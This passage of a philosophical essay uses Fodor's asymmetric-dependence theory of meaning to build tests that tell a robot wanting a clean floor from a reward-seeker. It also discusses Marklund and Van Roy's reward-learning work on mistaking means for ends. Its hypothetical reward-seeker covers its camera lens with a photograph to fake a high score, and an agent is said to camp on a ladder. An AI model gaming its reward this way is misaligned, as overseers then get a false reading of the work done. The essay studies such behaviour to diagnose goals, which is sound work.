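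| What changes | Mice still trigger the symbol | Shrews still trigger the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Mousy looks lose their effect on the symbol | No | No |
| Shrews no longer look mousy to the person | Yes | No |
| Mice no longer look mousy, perhaps after a disfiguring disease | No | Yes |

Fodor needs it to be true that shrews would stop causing the "mouse" symbol if mice did, and false that mice would stop if shrews did. He has to suppose that mousy looks lose their effect to get the first result, and that the person learns to tell shrews from mice to get the second. If mousy looks lost their effect in both cases, each connection would depend on the other, and if the animal's appearance changed in both cases, neither would. Cummins admits that he can't refute somebody who lays down a different rule for each question, but he doubts that such a contrived pair of claims could be why a symbol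 means "mouse".

Fodor defends his view by considering the smallest change that would break each connection. Learning about shrews seems a smaller change than breaking the link between mousy looks and the symbol. Cummins replies that people who learned about shrews might become unsure about both animals. Similarly, doctors can explain how two diseases differ and still confuse them in their patients.

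Putnam doubts that the smallest change is always the one Fodor needs. In *A Theory of Reference*, he considers people who pretend to be soldiers and so prompt others to use the word "soldier". It is hard to see how they could fail to do so while the word keeps its meaning. Perhaps they would fail only if the word meant something else, in which case real soldiers would not prompt it either. Fodor could appeal to a world in which everybody infallibly spots impostors, but that world seems very unlike ours. If asked what would happen if cats didn't prompt the word "cat", Putnam would ask which situation was meant.

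For things that don't exist, there may be no smallest change. Uslu discusses Lynne Rudder Baker's example of the *shunicorn*, a small horned zebra that looks just like a unicorn. A world with unicorns seems no nearer to ours than a world with shunicorns, so nothing makes one connection more basic than the other. Uslu answers that the symbol for unicorns is built from symbols for horses and horns, which do exist. This answer may work for unicorns, but it doesn't help with mice.

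A robot could easily have the same structure as the mouse symbol. Such a robot might want to please its owner, and pursue clean floors and high scores because it believes the owner likes both equally. Its wish to please the owner corresponds to the mousy looks.

| What the observer changes | Still pursues clean floors | Still pursues high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces the robot that the owner no longer cares about clean floors | No | Yes |
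| Convinces the robot that the owner no longer cares about high scores | Yes | No |
| Removes the robot's wish to please the owner | No | No |

Two observers test the same robot without making a technical mistake, and both reach the wrong conclusion. The first ends the robot's interest in clean floors by removing its wish to please, and it stops pursuing scores too. In an untouched copy, she ends the interest in scores by changing the robot's belief about the owner, and it continues to clean. Conditions 2 and 3 both hold, so she concludes that the goal concerns the outcome. The second observer removes the wish to please to end the interest in scores, and changes a belief to end the interest in floors. By the same reasoning, he concludes that the robot is a reward-seeker.

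An observer should at least make the same kind of change in both directions. If she changes beliefs about the owner both times, she will find that neither pursuit depends on the other, whereas if she removes the wish to please both times, she will find that each depends on the other. Neither procedure gives a false verdict, but they still disagree about whether the pursuits depend on each other.

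In a reply that Mariano quotes, Fodor counts a world where cows stop prompting "cow" as nearer to ours than one where trees also start prompting it, because the second world involves an extra change. For the robot, changing its belief about floors and removing its wish to please are one change each, so Fodor's way of ranking changes doesn't decide between them.

A better measure is how much else the change affects. A robot with no wish to please its owner will also stop watering the owner's plants and fetching the newspaper, while one that has only learned that the owner doesn't mind dirt will keep doing both. This favours changing the belief, at least as a way to remove one interest at a time. But the number of chores affected depends on which ones the observer includes, so Putnam could fairly complain that she has chosen her measure to suit herself.

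There are also reasons to make the broader change. If the owner is about to sell the robot, and the robot has no wish to please the buyer, the broader change is the one that will happen. The broader change can also reveal something the narrow changes miss, because two pursuits that survive each other's loss but vanish together under a broader change probably serve a common purpose. The observer should use both procedures and, when they disagree, look for a third candidate, which here is the owner's pleasure.

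This objection also applies to goals, and better technique won't remove it. But it is less serious for goals than for Fodor's theory, which needed one answer that held whatever situation anybody had in mind, because what a symbol means shouldn't vary with an inquirer's interests. The robot's observer can answer Putnam's question by describing the intervention she made, but her verdict then has to include that description. For example, she can report that the robot stops pursuing scores when it no longer wants to please its owner. If she says only that its pursuit of scores depends on its pursuit of clean floors, she leaves out how she reached that verdict.

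### Degrees of dependence

At forty-five, the miser was somewhere in between. He had begun skipping holidays to save money, but would have saved much less if he had known he would never spend it. A yes-or-no verdict fits him badly, as it does the robot with weights (0.9, 0.1).

The observer can instead measure how much of one pursuit disappears with the other. When the robot loses its interest in clean floors, the highest cost at which it will still polish falls from *b* + *ap* to *b*, so the share that disappears is

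*ap* / (*b* + *ap*).

This is how much the pursuit of the score depends on the pursuit of the floor. Scrubbing gives the dependence in the opposite direction, *bq* / (*a* + *bq*). With *p* and *q* at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Dependence of score on floor | Dependence of floor on score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.57 | 0.38 |
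| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |

Doubling a robot's weights leaves these figures unchanged, as it should, but they vary with the robot's beliefs. If *p* drops to 0.5, the middle-column figure for the robot with weights (0.9, 0.1) falls from 0.89 to 0.82, although the robot cares about floors and scores exactly as much as before. An observer comparing two robots therefore has to make sure they hold the same beliefs about the link.

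Rupert's theory suggests a different measure, based on how often encounters with a kind of thing trigger the symbol. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a symbol occurs in four of six encounters with one natural kind, all three encounters with a second and one of four with a third. The symbol means the second kind, which has the highest success rate, even though the first has triggered it more times. For the robot, we would compare how often it works when only the floor is at stake with how often it works when only the score is.

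Success rates can mislead, though, because they partly measure how easy something is to recognise. A small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, and on Rupert's theory the child's symbol would then mean the question. A robot may respond more reliably to scores because a number is easier to read than the state of a floor. Measuring the most the robot would give up for each avoids this problem, provided the observer explains to the robot what is on offer.

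Measuring dependence by degree doesn't solve the problem of choosing an intervention. The robot that wants to please its owner behaves as if its weights were (0.5, 0.5). Its pursuit of scores depends on its pursuit of floors to degree 0.47 if the observer convinces it that the owner doesn't care about floors, but to degree 1 if the observer removes its wish to please the owner.

Two agents can also have the same degrees for different reasons. A robot that always cares equally about floors and scores may get the same average as one that cares only about floors on weekdays and only about scores at weekends. Someone deciding whether to leave the camera unguarded on a Saturday needs to know which robot they have. Even for a robot that never varies, knowing the 0.89 figure isn't enough to predict whether it will polish a dirty floor, because that depends on what it would lose by doing so and how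 large a score it expects.

The greatest loss is the idea of a mistake, which Fodor introduced asymmetric dependence to protect. If a symbol were 57% about dogs and 38% about foxes, it would be hard to say whether someone who applied it to a fox had made a mistake. It is just as hard to say whether the robot that gives weight 0.6 to a clean floor and 0.4 to a high score makes a mistake when someone secretly covers its lens and it goes back to its charger. A robot that wanted only a clean floor would have failed without knowing it, and one that wanted only a high score would have succeeded. This robot has received 0.4 of the 1.0 it believes it has.

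## Whether the test assumes what it is meant to find

A person can mistake a fox for a dog only if they can already think about dogs. Several of Fodor's critics concluded that the dog symbol can't get its meaning from asymmetric dependence, because the dependence exists only once the symbol has a meaning. The test for goals faces a similar objection, because it takes the content of an agent's beliefs for granted.

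### Why should foxes depend on dogs?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the objection as a question about what could make Fodor's dependence hold. The symbol "X" is a chemical event in the brain that many things in nature should be able to produce, so why would foxes produce it only because dogs do? Fodor wanted to use the dependence to explain meaning, so the explanation of the dependence can't itself rely on meaning. That rules out the tempting answer that "X" means dog, another symbol means fox, and the owner associates foxes with dogs, even though this may well be true.

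The encyclopedia attributes objections of this kind to Adams and Aizawa (1994), Wallis (1995), Gibson (1996) and Seager's *Fodor's Theory of Content* (1993). Seager concluded that the theory fails to pick out the right cause from all the influences on a symbol and leads to the absurd result that everything with a cause has a meaning. *Mentalese semantics and the naturalized mind* also argues that Fodor presupposes what he set out to explain, but concludes that we can keep explaining people by their beliefs and desires if we accept a broader naturalism than his.

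Putnam asked what situation Fodor was imagining when he supposed that cats don't prompt the word "cat". An obvious answer, which Putnam considers in *A Theory of Reference*, is that the word refers to some other animal. This answer would "beg the whole question" for Fodor, because he is trying to explain reference.

Putnam also thinks Fodor's notion of a cause depends on aboutness. When a pressure cooker explodes, we say a stuck valve caused the explosion. We don't say the absence of holes in the rest of the pot caused it, although a hole would have prevented it. We single out the valve because of what interests us, and being interested in something means thinking about it.

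Counting every contributing factor as a cause doesn't solve Fodor's problem. The past habits of English speakers contribute to every use of "cat". They would still contribute if the word came to mean something else and cats stopped prompting it, but without them there would be no such word for cats to prompt. So the cats' effect on the word depends on the habits' effect, but not the reverse, and the theory implies that "cat" refers to those habits.

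### A defence of Fodor, and where it fails

A defender can point out that Fodor's three conditions mention laws and dependencies but not meaning. Fodor can say what meaning consists in without saying what produces the dependencies, just as we can say that a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, without mentioning the chemical bonds that make it break. According to Putnam, Fodor defends his use of laws in a related way, by treating lawlikeness as a relation between properties in the world, not a feature of sentences.

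This answers the charge that the conditions are circular as written, but critics can still ask whether anything except meaning could produce the asymmetric dependence. If nothing could, a symbol would need a meaning before it could satisfy the conditions.

A brain mechanism that detects doglike shapes would explain why dogs and foxes both trigger "X" without appeal to meaning. But both animals would trigger it in the same way, like Cummins's mice and shrews, so the mechanism gives no reason to call the dog connection more basic than the fox connection.

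The case in which a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows is no easier to explain. Fodor held that thinking is computation, so one symbol could lead to another because of its form, as a calculator gets from "2 + 2" to "4" without anybody interpreting the symbols. But this process would continue even if cows could no longer trigger the cow symbol, so the required dependence is missing. If the defender says the process would stop because the symbol would no longer be about cows, he is again using meaning to explain the dependence.

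He might accept the dependence as an unexplained basic fact, but it would then be as mysterious as the belief it is meant to explain. This would defeat the purpose of the theory as Boghossian describes it, which is to make it intelligible that an arrangement of molecules could amount to believing that Lully was a better composer than Purcell.

Boghossian also argues that Fodor still relies on special circumstances in which only dogs cause the dog symbol. If dogs are the basic cause, there must be some possible situation in which they are the only cause. Fodor would then have to describe that situation without mentioning meaning, and the situation would have to exclude ordinary trains of thought as well as mistakes.

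Fodor could use asymmetric dependence only to explain why applying the dog symbol to a fox is an error, and rely on another theory for how symbols come to be about anything. Manfredi and Summerfield point out that these two problems need not share a solution, which gives him some reason to separate them. The circularity objection would then no longer apply, but Fodor would have given up his main ambition.

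### Two uses of the test

Suppose a robot seeks a high score only because it wants a clean floor and believes a high score indicates one. If it stopped wanting a clean floor, it would stop seeking a high score. Our explanation of this dependence relies on a want and a belief, both of which have content.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the test is for. The objection defeats the test's four conditions as a theory of what *makes* a goal concern the floor, because they hold only if the robot already has states that are about floors and scores. Leaving out the wants and beliefs wouldn't help, because that would leave only a regular connection between the robot's movements and the state of the floor, which any machine that pushes a brush around has.

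Someone else might use the test to *find out* which goal the robot has. The goal ought then to explain the dependence. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever because infections cause fevers, and this isn't circular, because she isn't claiming that an infection consists in having a fever. Similarly, the robot's observer works out what a robot that wants a clean floor would do after it stopped wanting one, and what a reward-seeker would do, and then watches what the robot does.

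The observer assumes that the robot has goals and beliefs, but she doesn't assume which goal it has. Her reasoning would be circular if she used her favoured answer to interpret the result. For example, she might conclude that an edit had removed the robot's interest in clean floors because the robot stopped polishing, and then treat the same change in behaviour as evidence that polishing depended on that interest. She needs separate evidence that the edit removed the interest.

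The objection therefore damages the test as a theory of what goals are, but not as a way of telling one goal from another. So we should read the four conditions as describing evidence for a goal, as a list of symptoms describes evidence for a disease.

### Does the test only restate the difference between ends and means?

If a robot wants a high score only for the sake of a clean floor, one might say the clean floor is its end and the score is a means. The test would then be a complicated way to state the familiar distinction between means and ends.

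This is right for some robots. Suppose the owner calls a professional cleaner whenever the score has been high for a week, and the robot raises the score to bring the cleaner. Conditions 2 and 3 then describe what it is for the score to be a means. The distinction between ends and means isn't new, but spelling it out this way is still useful, because Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also compares what an agent would do in different situations and yet doesn't separate the two.

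Foxes, however, are not a means to dogs. A person who applies the dog symbol to a fox has mistaken one thing for another, and people can make the same kind of mistake about things they want. A small child might want her feverish brother to get well and think that being well just is having a thermometer that reads 37. If she dips the thermometer in cold water, she will think she has already cured him. The reading isn't a means to his health, because she doesn't expect it to *make* him well.

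A robot that wants only a clean floor could likewise be interested in the score for any of the reasons in this table.

| How the robot regards a high score | Would it cover the lens with a photograph of a clean floor? | What would end its interest in the score? |
|---|---|---|
| As a means: it brings the cleaner | Yes | Learning that the cleaner has retired |
| As a sign: it shows that the floor is clean | No, because the score would no longer show this | Learning that every photograph gets full marks |
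| As the outcome itself: a floor with a high score is a clean floor | Yes | Learning that a dirty floor can get a high score |

The second robot cares about the score only in that it sweeps until the number goes up. All three robots would stop caring about scores if they stopped caring about clean floors, but would still want clean floors if they stopped caring about scores. This asymmetry is the same for all three, although only the first robot treats the score as a means.

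A critic could say that the test restates a broader distinction, between what an agent wants for its own sake and what it wants because of some further belief. That seems fair, but the distinction matters because the third robot is easy to misjudge. Like a reward-seeker, it covers the lens and expects nothing further from the score, so an observer who asked only whether the score was a means to something else would conclude that the robot wanted the score for its own sake. If she explained that the floor under the photograph was still dirty, the third robot would take the photograph down, while a reward-seeker would leave it up.

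Covering the lens is therefore a mistake for the third robot but not for the reward-seeker.

For this to be a mistake, the robot must have some idea of a clean floor that goes beyond a high score. The child has an idea of health that goes beyond the thermometer reading if she also cares whether her brother eats and runs about. An observer could check whether the robot ever sweeps under the sofa, out of the camera's view. If the robot has no separate idea of a clean floor, its goal is indeterminate.

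### How choices can confuse goals with beliefs

These checks work only if the observer knows what the robot believes, which its choices may not reveal. In the two-weight model, polishing is worth *b* + *ap* and scrubbing is worth *a* + *bq*. The robots in this table have different weights and different credences, but each chore is worth the same to all of them.

| Weights (*a*, *b*) | Credences (*p*, *q*) | Polishing, scrubbing | Polishing, scrubbing once *p* = *q* = 0 |
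|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50, 1.00 | 0, 1.00 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 |

An observer who measured exactly how much each robot would give up for each chore still could not tell them apart. The first robot polishes because it thinks polishing may clean the floor, while the others polish for the score. Their valuations differ only in the last column, where she has given them all the same beliefs.

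Designers face this problem when they try to learn what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook more vegetables, but if she dislikes vegetables and thinks they are healthier, it should look for healthier ice cream.

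Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a method for separating the two. A person sees two short histories of a robot's behaviour and says which she prefers. In their example, she wants the robot to reach some treasure quickly. In one history the robot moves one step to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it moves two steps towards the treasure. If she thinks the left edge is a dead end, she may prefer the second. If she thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers the first.

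In an example of the method, the grid is a row of seven cells numbered 0 to 6. The robot starts in cell 1. Reaching the treasure in cell 6 is worth 10, and each step is worth −1. History A ends in cell 0 and history B in cell 3. The table gives the person's valuation of each history.

| | Reward so far | Future reward if the edge is a wall | Total | Future reward if the row wraps around | Total |
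|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | −1 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| History B | −2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

A person who believes the wall is there chooses B, while a person who wants exactly the same thing but believes the row wraps around chooses A.

Now suppose that there is a wall and that someone who believes there isn't one chooses A. An earlier method, by Bradley Knox and colleagues, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. If a program uses this method with a model that includes the wall and assumes she knows about it, the program will wrongly infer that she attaches a large reward to the left edge, when her choice came from her false belief.

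Another common method adds up only the rewards within each history and ignores what the person expects next. This can go wrong even if her expectations are correct. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state from which she expects 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state from which she expects −1. She chooses the first because its total is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. Given enough comparisons like this one, the method will assign the first action a higher reward than the second.

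### What the method needs

Marklund and Van Roy give each history the score

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) + *V*(*s*ₜ),

where *r* is the reward for taking an action in a state, and *V* is what the person expects to follow from the state *s*ₜ in which the history ends. They call this the *bootstrapped return*. Her goals are in *r*, and her beliefs about the future affect only *V*. The program learns both from her choices. It can separate them because rewards add up along the whole route, while *V* depends only on where the route ends.

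Marklund and Van Roy prove that any *r* and *V* that fit all the person's preferences between histories will give the right *r*, on two assumptions:

1. A reward function can represent her preferences about how the whole future might go.
2. She compares two short histories as if each continued in the way she imagines, and she imagines that the difference between them eventually wears off.

Her picture of the future needn't be accurate, but the program needs a great many comparisons, and her choices have to match her preferences more often than not. Marklund and Van Roy point out that their method also relies on histories that show what happened, so that the person can judge to some extent whether she is getting what she wants. A record of her own actions might not contain that information.

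The experimenters tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the grid had walls, and the other believed that it wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, with a typical error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after roughly 15,000 comparisons. Learning slowed when they multiplied one person's expectations by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in expected future reward then influenced the choices more. The simulated people followed the scoring rule by design, so the experiment doesn't establish that real people follow it.

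The experimenters could speed up learning by comparing only histories that ended in the same state. *V* is then equal for both histories and cancels out, so any preference between them must come from what happened along the way.

The robot's observer can borrow this idea. She offers the robot a choice between two afternoons. In one, the floor is clean from two until four and the score is low; in the other, the floor is dirty and the score is high. Both end with the same dirty floor, an empty score file and an owner who remembers nothing. The robot can't prefer either afternoon for its later effects, so choosing the clean floor is better evidence that it wants a clean floor for its own sake. A reward-seeker that would normally refuse a fake high score, for fear that its owner would switch it off, no longer has that reason to refuse. The afternoons must also match in other respects, such as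 how pleased the owner is during them.

### When a program learns a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues show that a small confusion between means and ends can have large effects. In their example, an agent moves between an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal state worth a large amount *M*. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal. Afterwards it returns to the ordinary state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε.

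Let *M* be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the ordinary state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer's program has mistakenly given the intermediate state a reward of 5 because people like to see the agent get there. Under the program's reward, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

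In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on a reward function learned from human choices, and the agents climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to the same confusion, since people had approved of the ladder because it led to the key, but the learned reward function rewarded the ladder itself.

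If such an agent came to believe that the ladder no longer led to the key, it might well stay on the ladder. The test would then imply that its goal concerns the ladder. This could be true even though the agent's trainers saw the ladder only as a means to the key. An observer who attributed the trainers' goal to the agent would be wrong.

### Mistakes that the method can't separate

Marklund and Van Roy's method assumes that the person attaches rewards to the states in the program's records. If those records contain pictures of the floor but not the floor itself, the program can learn only how much she values pictures. Marklund and Van Roy leave aside cases in which a person sees only part of what happened, but warn that an agent may then pursue whatever looks good to her. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) adds that a person may divide the world differently from the program,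 which then has to work out her categories as well as her rewards.

The robot that believes a high score means a clean floor has this problem. Offered the two afternoons, it will choose the one with the high score because it thinks the floor will be clean then. The matching evenings don't help, since its error is about the afternoon. The program will attach the reward to the score, and the observer will wrongly conclude that the robot seeks reward. To avoid this, she has to explain that a floor can be dirty while its score is high, and make sure the robot has understood, before she asks it to choose.
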